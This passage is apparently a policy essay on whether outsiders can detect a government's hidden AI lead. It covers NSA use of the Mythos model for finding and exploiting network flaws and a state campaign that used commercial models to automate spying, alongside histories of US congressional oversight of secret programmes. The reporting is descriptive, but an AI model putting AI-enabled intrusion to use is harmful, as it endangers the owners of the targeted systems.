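But partly disclosing a secret also causes problems. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the newest encryption standards, after showing the results to the government and a panel of outside cryptographers. Rumours had already been spreading for two weeks. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was reviewing claims that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA. The papers did not concern RSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’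 discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one described an attack that would need a quantum computer and an impossible number of operations, while the other three supported the security of lattice encryption. Publishing the papers let experts quickly dispel the scare.

They could not do the same for the unnamed weaknesses. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to new encryption immediately. The same day, it joined two other bodies in saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In its guidance, the NSA listed several encryption methods to remove, including some commonly used to secure websites, without saying that anyone had broken them. A long list usefully hides the weak method, much as bombing extra targets hid the fact that a raid relied on Ultra intelligence, but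 it also leaves a hospital or a bank unable to tell which of its systems to replace first.

The NSA's role is awkward because it reads other countries' messages as well as protecting American ones. It could exploit a weakness in foreign systems until their owners learned of it, so it has a reason to want the details kept secret. In this case it publicly urged people to abandon the older methods, which would be odd if its main aim were to exploit them. Outsiders still cannot tell how long it knew about the weakness before warning the public, or whether it asked the companies to withhold more than they otherwise would have.

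How long the methods will stay secret depends on other researchers. Two companies independently found weaknesses of this kind within months of each other, so a third could easily do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems off the old encryption by mid-2027. American agencies have until 2030 to protect the keys on their most important systems, and Matishak and Martin report a deadline of 2031 for signatures. If another laboratory rediscovers the attacks in a year or two, many of those systems will still be using the old encryption.

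## Judging from outside whether a government holds a hidden AI lead

The NSA's part in the encryption episode raises the larger question of whether outsiders can tell that a government has an AI capability nobody else has. A government can get ahead in more than one way. The way people usually imagine, a secret laboratory with a better model than any company's, is the hardest to hide.

### Four routes to a hidden lead

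A government could train its own frontier model. It would need the chips, electricity and researchers that the leading companies have, and it would have to keep adding to them to stay ahead. It would not depend on any company, and companies would not know what the model could do.

A cheaper way for a government to gain a hidden lead is to get exclusive use of a model that a company has trained but not released. Executive Order 14409 sets up a mild and fairly public version, in which developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The company's staff know about such an arrangement, and the lead shrinks when the company releases the model or a competitor catches up.

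A government could also adapt a commercial model using data that nobody else has, such as decades of intercepted messages. People who test the public version would then have only a rough idea of what the adapted version can do.

Finally, a government could use an ordinary model and keep secret what the model discovers, such as software flaws. If the model finds an unknown flaw in a router that a foreign ministry uses, an agency may be able to read the ministry's traffic until someone else finds the flaw and fixes it. Anyone with a similar model can search the same router, so the agency needs a steady supply of new flaws.

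A government doesn't need a copy of a model to use it for spying. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) mentions that China used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations. Anthropic discovered the campaign because the hackers were using its service, but no company monitors a copy that an agency runs on its own classified network.

### Where the best models were in late 2026

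As far as outsiders can tell, private companies had the best models in late 2026 and governments were trying to get access to them. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models". He did not say which models the agency was using, or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. NSPM-11, a presidential directive from June, required agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff without delay, which suggests that many staff did not have them.

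Government users sometimes got new models after the public did. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly in July 2026, but federal customers could not use it through OpenAI's government-approved service until August. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, cites a Pentagon official who illustrated the department's agility by saying it had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of the commercial release. These were ordinary purchases, and a secret arrangement could exist alongside them. But an agency that already had a much better model of its own would have little reason to adopt commercial ones so quickly.

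The same article reports that the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had already spent billions on AI, and that little of this work anticipated what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking. Himes is cleared to oversee the agencies, so it would be odd for him to argue this if he knew they already had better models, though they might have them without his knowledge.

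Some older evidence comes from Gilbert Herrera, who ran the NSA's Research Directorate when language models became famous. The directorate is the largest research organisation in American intelligence, and part of its job is to prevent technological surprise. In The Record's *The NSA’s research chief on emerging tech* (2023), Herrera said that AI was developing "much faster than I ever expected" and that what it had done with writing was "beyond belief". Someone whose agency had built a large language model years earlier would probably have been less surprised. MeriTalk also reports that he discussed the high cost of entry for building one. He did not say whether the NSA had language models before the companies did, and he could hardly have said so in an interview if it had.

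Officials fought at length in court and in the newspapers over whether the government could use Anthropic's product, probably because some of them needed it. An agency could hide a frontier model of its own by publicly asking companies for theirs, but the first explanation is much simpler, because the second requires the whole dispute to have been part of the cover story.

### The NSA and Mythos

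Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect banks, power plants and other services from hackers. An Anthropic official would not tell Axios whether the company had briefed the Pentagon.

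In February, the Defense Department moved to cut Anthropic off after the company refused to supply its models without assurances that the military would not use them for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department later labeled the company a "supply chain risk". The NSA is part of the department, so the ban seemed to apply to it too.

In Axios' *Scoop* on the NSA later that April, two sources said the agency was using Mythos Preview anyway. Anthropic had named only 12 of the about 40 organisations with access to the model, and one source said the NSA was among the others. Axios could not establish how the agency was using it, although most other users were scanning their own networks for flaws. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

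CISA had no access to the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* on that agency. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it got full access only around 10 June. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, but it is unclear whether this contributed to the delay. For about two months, then, an agency that spies on foreign networks could use Mythos to search for flaws, while the agency that warns American hospitals and utilities about flaws could not. This matters even if nobody planned it, because the civilian side can argue better over whether to exploit a flaw or get it fixed if it has seen what the model finds.

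In June the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping the agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations and customise the model for "specialized applications". The newspaper's sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. They did not know whether the engineers were assisting live operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) adds that the agency first ran Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's systems, before exploring offensive use.

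The NSA never had exclusive access to the model, since its British counterparts also had it. The White House kept access limited for a while by rejecting Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more companies. Officials were concerned about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. But by June, the company had expanded access to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

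According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), the administration also cut off part of the NSA that month when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and some analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5. The agency's red teams, who attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does, reportedly lost Mythos too, because they had received it through the same early-access programme as the banks and software companies. A government that relies on a company's model for its lead can therefore lose that lead through another department's decision. The administration later lifted the controls.

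The most dramatic claim about Mythos also concerned the red teams' work, and came from Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee. Warner said the NSA's director, Joshua Rudd, had told him that the model took only hours to break into nearly all of the government's classified systems. An American official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, relays a more modest version from a single unnamed official, who said that Mythos found flaws within hours during a controlled test. Finding a flaw is much easier than using it to break in. Outsiders cannot tell whether Warner got Rudd's account wrong or an official played down an accurate one.

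By August, officials were telling the New York Times that the NSA had permission to use Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the military's defences and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A recently departed senior official said giving up the model would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources. Warner's remark is the closest thing to on-the-record confirmation that the NSA used Mythos at all, and it is second-hand. The reports leave open whether the agency has used a flaw that Mythos found to break into anything, and how many such flaws it has kept to itself.

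### How far internal models are ahead of public ones

The value of exclusive access depends on how long companies have a capability before everyone else gets it. In the AI Futures essay, Kokotajlo guessed that this lead was three to nine months for companies in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also complained in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that laboratories developed models in secret and announced them only on release. Companies do not usually publish when a model first showed an ability, so the lead is hard to measure.

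Mythos is a newer case that does not fit the pattern METR described. Anthropic announced the model while withholding it, so the public knew about the capability months before it could use it. In June the company was still considering a wider release, with some of the cyber abilities scaled back. By late August, Defense One reported that OpenAI and others had introduced models with similar capabilities. Anyone who relied on Mythos for a lead therefore had less than five months after the announcement before rival products appeared, plus however long Anthropic had already been using the model internally.

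Comparing one country's secret models with another's public ones can exaggerate a lead. American experts estimated in August that China was perhaps six months behind, or less. If that describes released models, and American companies wait three to nine months before releasing a model (Kokotajlo's range), an agency using an American company's internal model might be nine to fifteen months ahead of anything the Chinese public can use. But Chinese companies have unreleased models too. If they wait equally long, the lead over a Chinese agency with the same kind of access is about six months.

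### Chips, electricity, construction and budgets

A leak exposed the NSA's use of Mythos. Without a leak, outsiders have to rely on outward signs, and the physical ones mostly help show whether a government is training its own model.

Training takes a huge number of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. As an illustration, take 250,000 of them at about 1.4 kilowatts each, counting their share of the servers and cooling:

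250,000 × 1.4 kW = 350,000 kW = 350 MW

Over a year that comes to about 3 terawatt-hours, roughly what 290,000 American homes use. A utility has to plan for such a customer years ahead, and the new power lines and substation show up in planning documents and satellite images. By comparison, the NSA's data centre in Bluffdale, Utah, has a capacity of about 65 megawatts, enough for some 46,000 of these chips.

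Electricity use shows the size of a facility but not its purpose. Chips draw much the same power whether they are training a frontier model, breaking ciphers or forecasting the weather, and outsiders cannot tell which without an agreed inspection. A government could spread the work over ten 35-megawatt sites, with some loss of efficiency, or rent space in a company's data centre, where its use would look like the company's. A project that only runs a finished model is even harder to detect, since a thousand accelerators need only 1.4 megawatts, about what a large hospital might use.

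Satellite pictures of a data centre under construction show its cooling equipment and backup generators, which give a rough idea of its capacity before it starts running. A large data centre on a military base is more suspicious than one in an industrial park. But construction shows only the plans someone had two or three years ago, which may have changed since.

Chip sales are useful but incomplete evidence of a hidden lead. Only a few companies can make the best accelerators, and the seller would notice an order for 250,000. Outsiders would see much less, since a government can buy through a contractor or a cloud company whose ordinary orders are already enormous. Official export figures can also badly misstate China's capacity. The New York Times article notes that export controls could push Chinese buyers to the black market, and that some American companies concluded they were free to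 sell advanced chips to certain Chinese firms operating abroad. A count of legal exports to China would miss both kinds of purchase, and it would overstate capacity if some of the chips were unused for lack of electricity.

Budgets are even less useful to outsiders. The United States publishes its total intelligence spending, which was about $100 billion in the 2023 fiscal year and $106 billion in 2024. At an assumed $50,000 per accelerator, including the servers and the building, the hypothetical project would cost $12.5 billion, or $2.5 billion a year for five years. Total spending rose by more than twice that annual cost between 2023 and 2024, so ordinary growth could hide the project. A large AI budget can also be a false alarm, as the billions the agencies spent before Mythos show.

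### Departures, silence and unexplained patches

Unexplained departures of AI researchers are an unreliable sign of a secret government project. During the Second World War, many of America's best-known physicists disappeared from their universities to work on the atomic bomb. If several leading AI researchers with the same speciality left their jobs within a few months and none would say where they were going, they might have joined a secret project, or a start-up that wanted to hide its plans from competitors, which is common. The NSA's arrangement with Anthropic would not have led to such departures, because the embedded engineers still worked for Anthropic. Kokotajlo expects AI to do more of the research itself, so a future project could need fewer people than past secret projects did.

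Flerov inferred that the United States had a bomb programme when American physicists stopped publishing. Those physicists had no commercial reason to keep quiet, but AI companies routinely hide their methods from one another, so gaps in what the companies publish are weak evidence of government work.

Outsiders can infer more when a public body stops publishing. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. If the reports were right, the order would show that someone in government wanted to keep test results secret. It would not show that the government had a better model, because the center tests companies' models. But outsiders would lose one way of learning what the best models can do.

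When a security patch doesn't credit anyone for finding the flaw, the omission can be a clue that somebody knew about it before the public did. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a serious Windows flaw without saying who had found it. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a stolen NSA tool that exploited the flaw. The NSA had reportedly used the tool for years, and warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft.

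An outsider who tried the same thing in 2026 would have far more patches to examine. Mozilla alone used Mythos to help fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Patches can also reveal flaws that an agency reported to the software's maker, but not the ones it keeps secret so it can use them to spy. Those are patched only if someone else finds them.

Leaks have been more informative than any of these signs, but they too can mislead. The NSA's use of Mythos came out within weeks, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting in public and many people had a reason to talk. An arrangement that nobody inside objected to might stay secret for much longer.

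### How often the government has controlled new technology

Before weighing any sign of a hidden lead, an outsider needs some idea of how likely one was to begin with. One possible starting point is how often the American government has controlled important inventions, which an exploratory estimate puts at 28%. The estimate counts 7.7 of 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023 as under American government control, based mostly on coding by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways. The 7.7 is not a whole number because several parties shared control of some technologies. Control means being able to make at least half of the important decisions about a technology's development and use, so ordinary regulation does not count.

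The share was 35% in wars and during the Cold War, compared with 19% in peacetime. It was 38% for projects that cost the equivalent of a billion dollars or more, compared with 24% for cheaper ones. Adjusting for international tension and the high cost of AGI gives an estimate of about 30% for AGI.

One critic objected that the list scores the government as having had no control over the aeroplane or the decoding of the human genome. Boeing and Lockheed worked for the government during the Second World War, and the government started, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. The aeroplane's score was defended on the grounds that the Wright brothers had no government ties when they invented it. The critic replied that, by that standard, AI would count as free of government control whatever happens, because the inventors of neural networks had little government involvement either.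 The critic's argument is stronger. If each of the two disputed cases counts as one full innovation, recoding both would raise the estimate from 28% to about 35%, a big change from two judgement calls. The list also mixes whole fields, such as nanotechnology, with single techniques, such as one for extending the range of hosts a virus can infect.

An initial estimate of the chance that an agency has secretly trained a better model than any company's should be well below 28%, even if that figure is accurate for what it measures. Government control of an invention does not make it secret, since the Human Genome Project published its results for everyone. And by late 2026 it was fairly clear that companies, not agencies, were developing frontier AI.

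### Weighing two signs

If the chance of a hidden government model is 5%, then out of 1,000 situations that look the same to an outsider, 50 would contain one and 950 would not. The numbers in this example are invented.

Satellite pictures then show a 350-megawatt data centre on a military base, with no announced purpose. Suppose an outsider would see this in 60% of the cases with a hidden model and in 10% of those without one, since the armed forces have other uses for computers. That leaves 30 cases with a hidden model and 95 without, so the chance rises to

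30 / (30 + 95) = 24%

Next, the outsider looks for well-known researchers who have left for undisclosed jobs and finds none. This would be reassuring if real projects usually caused visible departures. Suppose that no such departures would be seen in only 20% of cases with a real project, compared with 90% of cases without one. Then 6 of the 30 cases with a project remain, along with 85.5 of the 95 without, and the chance of a project falls to about 7%.

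But secrecy suppresses this sign. An agency can borrow a company's engineers or give its recruits cover jobs, so perhaps 70% of real projects would show no departures. In that case 21 of the 30 remain, and

21 / (21 + 85.5) ≈ 20%

The absence of departures lowers the estimate from 24% to 20%, instead of to 7%. How much a missing sign lowers the estimate depends on the ratio between the chance of seeing no sign if the project exists and the chance if it doesn't. When secrecy works well, the two chances are nearly equal, so the estimate barely changes.

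The silence is at most weak evidence of a hidden lead, although some people treat it as proof of how well the government is hiding something. Even if the government concealed every departure, all 30 cases would remain and the chance of a hidden lead would be 26%, only slightly above the 24% from before anyone looked.

The absence of a sign is stronger evidence when the sign is hard to hide. If the outsider had searched carefully for a large unexplained data centre and found none, the original 5% estimate would have fallen to about 2%, but not to zero, because the agency might be renting space from a company.

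A refusal to comment should usually not be treated as evidence either way. The NSA did not respond when Axios asked about Mythos, and it probably would not have responded even if it had never used the model. Agencies that answer every such question the same way do so partly to keep outsiders from inferring anything from their silence.

Two mistakes can distort the estimate more than a slightly wrong percentage. The first is counting the same fact twice. Someone who sees the data centre and then treats its electricity use as separate evidence of equal strength would raise the estimate from 24% to 65% without learning anything new. The second is starting from the wrong base rate. With a base rate of 28% instead of 5%, the same data centre and the same lack of departures (allowing for secrecy) give about 64% instead of 20%.

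The calculation also works only for kinds of lead that affect how likely the signs are. An agency using a commercial model to collect software flaws needs neither a 350-megawatt data centre nor famous recruits. An outsider would be about as likely to see each sign whether or not the agency was doing this, so the signs would barely change the estimate.

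## Overseeing a secret programme from inside government

The law lets certain legislators, judges and inspectors see secret material so that they can check the people who produce it. These cleared overseers can ask whether a secret programme exists instead of guessing from electricity use or job changes. But they have to know that there is something to ask about, and most of what they learn comes from the people running the programme.

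### Who in Congress hears about it

The general American rule, section 3092 of Title 50 of the US Code, requires intelligence agencies to keep two committees, one in each house of Congress, "fully and currently informed" of what they do. It covers important activities, both planned and under way, and failures, but makes an exception for "due regard" to protecting sources and methods. Each agency also decides for itself which activities it has to report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018).

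Congress tightened the rules for compartments in 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, an intelligence agency must notify the intelligence committees, the appropriations committees (which approve spending) and the leaders of both houses before it creates a compartment. The director of national intelligence must brief them on every compartment at least twice a year. Since December 2024, the law has also barred agencies from spending money on a new compartment before giving notice.

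Stricter rules apply to covert actions, which are attempts to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (section 3093) requires the president to sign a written finding that the action is necessary and to report the finding to both intelligence committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the two party leaders in each house and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

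The president must tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. After 180 days, the president must either show them the finding or give written reasons to the eight members for withholding it longer. The president can renew the restriction every 180 days indefinitely. The law also lets a president start a covert action before telling anyone in Congress, provided the president informs the committees "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define.

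| Kind of programme | Who normally hears | Who hears if officials restrict access |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection | Both intelligence committees | The chair and senior minority member of each, by custom |
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees, before it starts | The Gang of Eight |
| Military special access programme | The armed services and appropriations committees, 30 days before it starts | The chairs and senior minority members of those committees |

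The Gang of Four custom for collection programmes has no basis in statute. Officials brief the four members orally, and nobody takes notes. For military programmes, the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* lets the secretary of defense waive parts of the required reports to Congress. The secretary must then give the missing information about these "waived" programmes to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, at most a dozen people. The waiver does not cover the 30-day notice, but the law does not specify how much the notice must contain.

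The same break-in to a foreign network could fall under any of the three rows. If the NSA does it to collect intelligence, the intelligence committees should hear of it. If a military command does it to prepare for a possible war, the Pentagon may call it "operational preparation of the environment", which the Congressional Research Service says does not require the notice given for covert action. If the aim is secret sabotage, the president may have to sign a finding. Congress has complained that the military overuses the preparation label. An AI model that finds a way into a network could serve all three purposes, so officials' choice of label would determine which members of Congress heard about it and how soon.

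### Inspectors, judges and auditors

Inspectors general work inside the agencies with their own auditors and investigators, and report to both the agency head and Congress. They can read far more files than a legislator can. However, the CIA director or the secretary of defense can stop an inspector's investigation to protect national security, and must then explain the decision to Congress.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hears only from government lawyers before it approves surveillance. Other courts review secret programmes less often because someone has to sue first, and the government can then ask the judge to exclude evidence as a state secret.

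The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress and has thousands of staff. Of the auditors who oversee secret programmes, it has the best technical staff but the weakest access. In 2001 it told Congress that it had a legal right to the records of every federal agency, including the CIA. The intelligence agencies resisted this for years, and in 2010 Congress let the director of national intelligence write the rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011) tells agencies to cooperate with the auditors and not to refuse them categorically. But it generally keeps them out of "core" intelligence work, including collection, analysis and funding, and bars them from anything about covert action. McClanahan (2023), a lawyer who has often sued the agencies, told a Senate subcommittee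 that the directive only "reluctantly admitted" the GAO's authority.

Britain relies on one committee, the Intelligence and Security Committee, for most of this work. Its nine members come from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from the committee, and it can usually examine operations only after they have ended. It sends its reports to the prime minister before publishing them. In October 2019 it submitted a report on Russian interference in British politics, but Boris Johnson did not clear it before that December's election, and it came out only in July 2020. American committees have more power because they control budgets. But Britain has a technical body that the American system lacks, the Technology Advisory Panel, which advises the judges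 who approve surveillance warrants.

### What Congress knew about the atomic bomb

In 1943 Harry Truman chaired a Senate committee that looked for waste in war production. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he noticed large sums going to something called "Expediting Production" and asked Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, what it was. His committee also wanted to visit a huge plutonium plant under construction near Pasco, Washington. Stimson asked him to leave the matter alone, and he did.

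The Manhattan Project had been using money that Congress had voted for the Army's engineers. By early 1944 its leaders expected to need at least $600 million in the next fiscal year, which was too much to hide without help from congressional leaders. On 18 February Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, briefed three leaders of the House. Four senators learned of the project in June. Catie Edmondson, a reporter interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, says Congress approved $800 million that year under "expediting production" without knowing it was paying for a bomb.

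The few members of Congress who knew about the Manhattan Project could not judge it themselves and could only decide whether they trusted Stimson, Marshall and Bush. One senator got a phone call an hour before his briefing and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Senator Elmer Thomas later wrote that he had never heard of nuclear fission before the meeting.

*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes the "growing restlessness" of other members. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, had told a House subcommittee behind closed doors that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, but had declined to answer several other questions. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who liked to turn up at military sites to look for waste, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told him and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself,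 but that eminent scientists and capable companies were behind it. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him for a while.

In May 1945 Engel and four other congressmen finally spent two days at the project's site in Tennessee, and came back convinced the money was well spent. Truman, by then president, had learned what the project was for only after Franklin Roosevelt's death on 12 April, about three months before the first test.

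The arrangement preserved secrecy in Congress, and the project produced a bomb. Kokotajlo's remark that Stalin knew about a project hidden from Congress is slightly unfair, since seven congressional leaders knew. But Soviet spies understood the bomb far better than any of the seven did. If the project had been failing, nobody in Congress could have found out except from the people spending the money.

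### Venona

On 1 February 1943 the US Army began trying to read encrypted Soviet telegrams, a project later called Venona. The National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019) says the codebreakers first broke into Soviet spies' own messages in the following years, and that the project translated about 3,000 messages before it ended in 1980. In 1947 the codebreakers found that someone in the War Department had been passing secrets to Moscow. The Army told the FBI in September of that year, but nobody officially briefed the CIA until 1953.

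President Truman probably never learned of Venona, although the evidence is incomplete. *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 2000), by the CIA's deputy historian, Michael Warner, discusses an FBI memorandum of October 1949. According to the memorandum, Admiral Earl Stone, who ran the codebreaking agency, wanted to tell the president and the head of the CIA, but Brigadier General Carter Clarke disagreed vehemently. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with Clarke and said he would take responsibility for telling the president if the material ever warranted it.

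Other FBI papers show that in October 1950 the bureau sent the White House a "carefully paraphrased" report identifying Harry Dexter White, a former senior Treasury official, as a Soviet spy. The evidence came from Venona, but the report probably did not explain how the bureau knew. Warner found no sign in Truman's papers that the report reached the president. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, had been sending allegations about White since 1945, and Truman had dismissed them as a "red herring", so another vague report might have made little impression on him anyway.

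William Weisband, a Soviet agent at the codebreakers' headquarters, had told Moscow about the codebreaking project by about 1948. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who also spied for Moscow, learned of it officially when he came to Washington in 1949. Withholding the project from the president after that did not keep it secret from the Soviet Union, but it meant that the president spoke publicly about Soviet espionage without seeing his government's best evidence.

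### Hidden money and a cancelled aircraft

The National Reconnaissance Office builds and operates American spy satellites. Its existence was secret until 1992. In 1994 members of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that they had not understood the full cost of its new headquarters in Virginia, which was more than $300 million. The next year it emerged that the office had accumulated over $1 billion in unspent funds, and by 1996 estimates of the total had risen to nearly $4 billion.

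The National Reconnaissance Office built up a surplus because Congress had paid for replacement satellites and many of the old ones lasted longer than expected. Programme managers kept the surplus in separate accounts, and because the figures were classified in separate compartments, few people could add them up. No money was stolen, but in February 1996 the director of central intelligence, John Deutch, removed the office's director and deputy director. An overseer could have found the problem by comparing the whole office's cash on hand with its planned spending, but the congressional committees mostly reviewed budgets one programme at a time.

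The Navy's A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft for carriers, unrelated to an earlier CIA spy plane of the same name. In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it under a contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. In April 1990 the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, told Congress that the programme was in good shape. In June the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the schedule and exceed the ceiling by more than they could afford. Cheney cancelled the programme on 7 January 1991, by which time the Navy had paid about $2.7 billion and received no aircraft.

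The compartment had kept out many of the officials who normally check a programme's costs, but secrecy was only part of the problem. A Navy inquiry found that a cost analyst inside the programme had forecast a large overrun and that her superiors had preferred a more optimistic figure. Giving outsiders more access would have helped mainly by letting the analyst report her forecast to someone other than her superiors.

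Secrecy then prevented the courts from deciding who was to blame. The contractors said they had failed partly because the government had not shared what it knew about stealth from earlier aircraft. The government replied that this knowledge was a state secret. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that neither side could recover money from the other on the claims that depended on the contractors' defence, because judges could not examine it. The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation.

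### Surveillance after 2001

In October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to collect certain communications into and out of the United States without a court's approval. The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005. In July 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies published a joint unclassified report, which is the best official account of who knew about the programme.

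For the programme's first year and a half, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who assessed whether it was legal. The inspectors called relying on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate". A colleague would normally have reviewed his work, but no one else in the office had access. After Yoo left in 2003, his successors found serious errors in how he had described the programme and the law. In March 2004 the department's leaders refused to certify part of the programme. The president renewed it anyway, then changed it after senior officials, including the FBI's director, prepared to resign.

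The NSA's own inspector general did not gain access to the programme until August 2002. The presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew about it until the New York Times revealed it. NSA directors gave members of Congress about 49 briefings on the programme between 2001 and January 2007, but only 17 of them before the newspaper's story.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, went to one of those early briefings in July 2003. Afterwards he wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand, because he could not show the letter to a typist. "I am neither a technician nor an attorney," he wrote, adding that he could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or counsel. He put a sealed copy in a secure room. The letter later proved that he had objected, but it did not change the programme.

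The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of small briefings say members who object can go directly to the president or cut off a programme's money. Neither option is much use in practice, because the president has usually approved the programme already and cutting its money takes the votes of colleagues who cannot be told why.

The legality of such small briefings is also doubtful. In 2006 analysts at the Congressional Research Service suggested that the administration might have had a duty to tell more than eight members. Pete Hoekstra, the House committee's chairman, accused the analysts of bias. Aftergood (2006), in *CRS, NSA and the Question of Congressional Notification*, argued that Hoekstra had misread the law. The text of the law supports Aftergood, because Congress created the Gang of Eight for covert actions, and the definition of covert action excludes work done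 mainly to acquire intelligence. The administration's best counterargument was the "due regard" exception, which is vague enough to support almost any restriction.

After part of the programme came under the surveillance court in 2006, oversight still relied on the NSA's own account. The court let the agency collect American phone records in bulk, on condition that analysts searched them only for numbers with a reasonable link to terrorism. In January 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records with an alert list of about 17,800 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had met that standard. The agency said that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. For over two and a half years, the judges had been approving a system that the NSA had described to them incorrectly. An agency running a complicated AI system could easily misdescribe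 it in good faith.

### Does telling more people do harm?

The argument for briefing only a few politicians is that politicians sometimes reveal secrets. In June 1943 Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, returned from a tour of the Pacific and told reporters that American submarines survived because Japanese depth charges exploded at too shallow a depth, and newspapers printed the remark. Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines, later estimated that it had led to the loss of ten submarines and 800 men. Nobody has shown that the Japanese changed their settings because of May, so Lockwood's estimate may be far too high, but May had certainly revealed information that could get sailors killed.

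Other legislators have kept much bigger secrets, and the people who gave away the secrets of the atomic bomb and Venona worked inside those programmes. The extra risk from briefing overseers depends on how many people already know. Suppose that everyone with access is equally likely to leak, and that an agency briefs the roughly 40 members of both intelligence committees and 20 of their staff. If 1,000 people already know, the briefing increases the risk by 6%. If only 100 know, it increases it by 60%. Members of Congress may be more likely than engineers to talk to reporters, though foreign intelligence services have had more success recruiting engineers and codebreakers. Restricting briefings to eight people makes some sense for a small operation about to begin, but very little for a large programme that will run for years.

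Cleared oversight has sometimes stopped a bad idea. In the winter of 1982–83 the CIA told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it planned to overthrow the military ruler of Suriname. Members of both parties thought the plan was foolish, and the administration dropped it. The members could judge it without technical help, and they heard about it in time to stop it.

Oversight has also worked when overseers read the records themselves. For four years the CIA told only the leaders of the intelligence committees that it was using brutal interrogation methods on prisoners. In 2009 Senate staff began reading more than six million pages of the agency's files. The summary they published in December 2014 concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress, the White House and the Justice Department inaccurate information about how harsh the methods were and how well they worked. The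 CIA disputed some of this. Comparing the briefings with the cables from the prisons was still a real check on what the agency had said, but it came after the programme had ended.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small independent agency whose members can read classified files, reviewed the phone records programme. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. But the board started its review only after Edward Snowden's leak, so much of the credit for this belongs to the leak.

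### Deeks's remedies, tested against these cases

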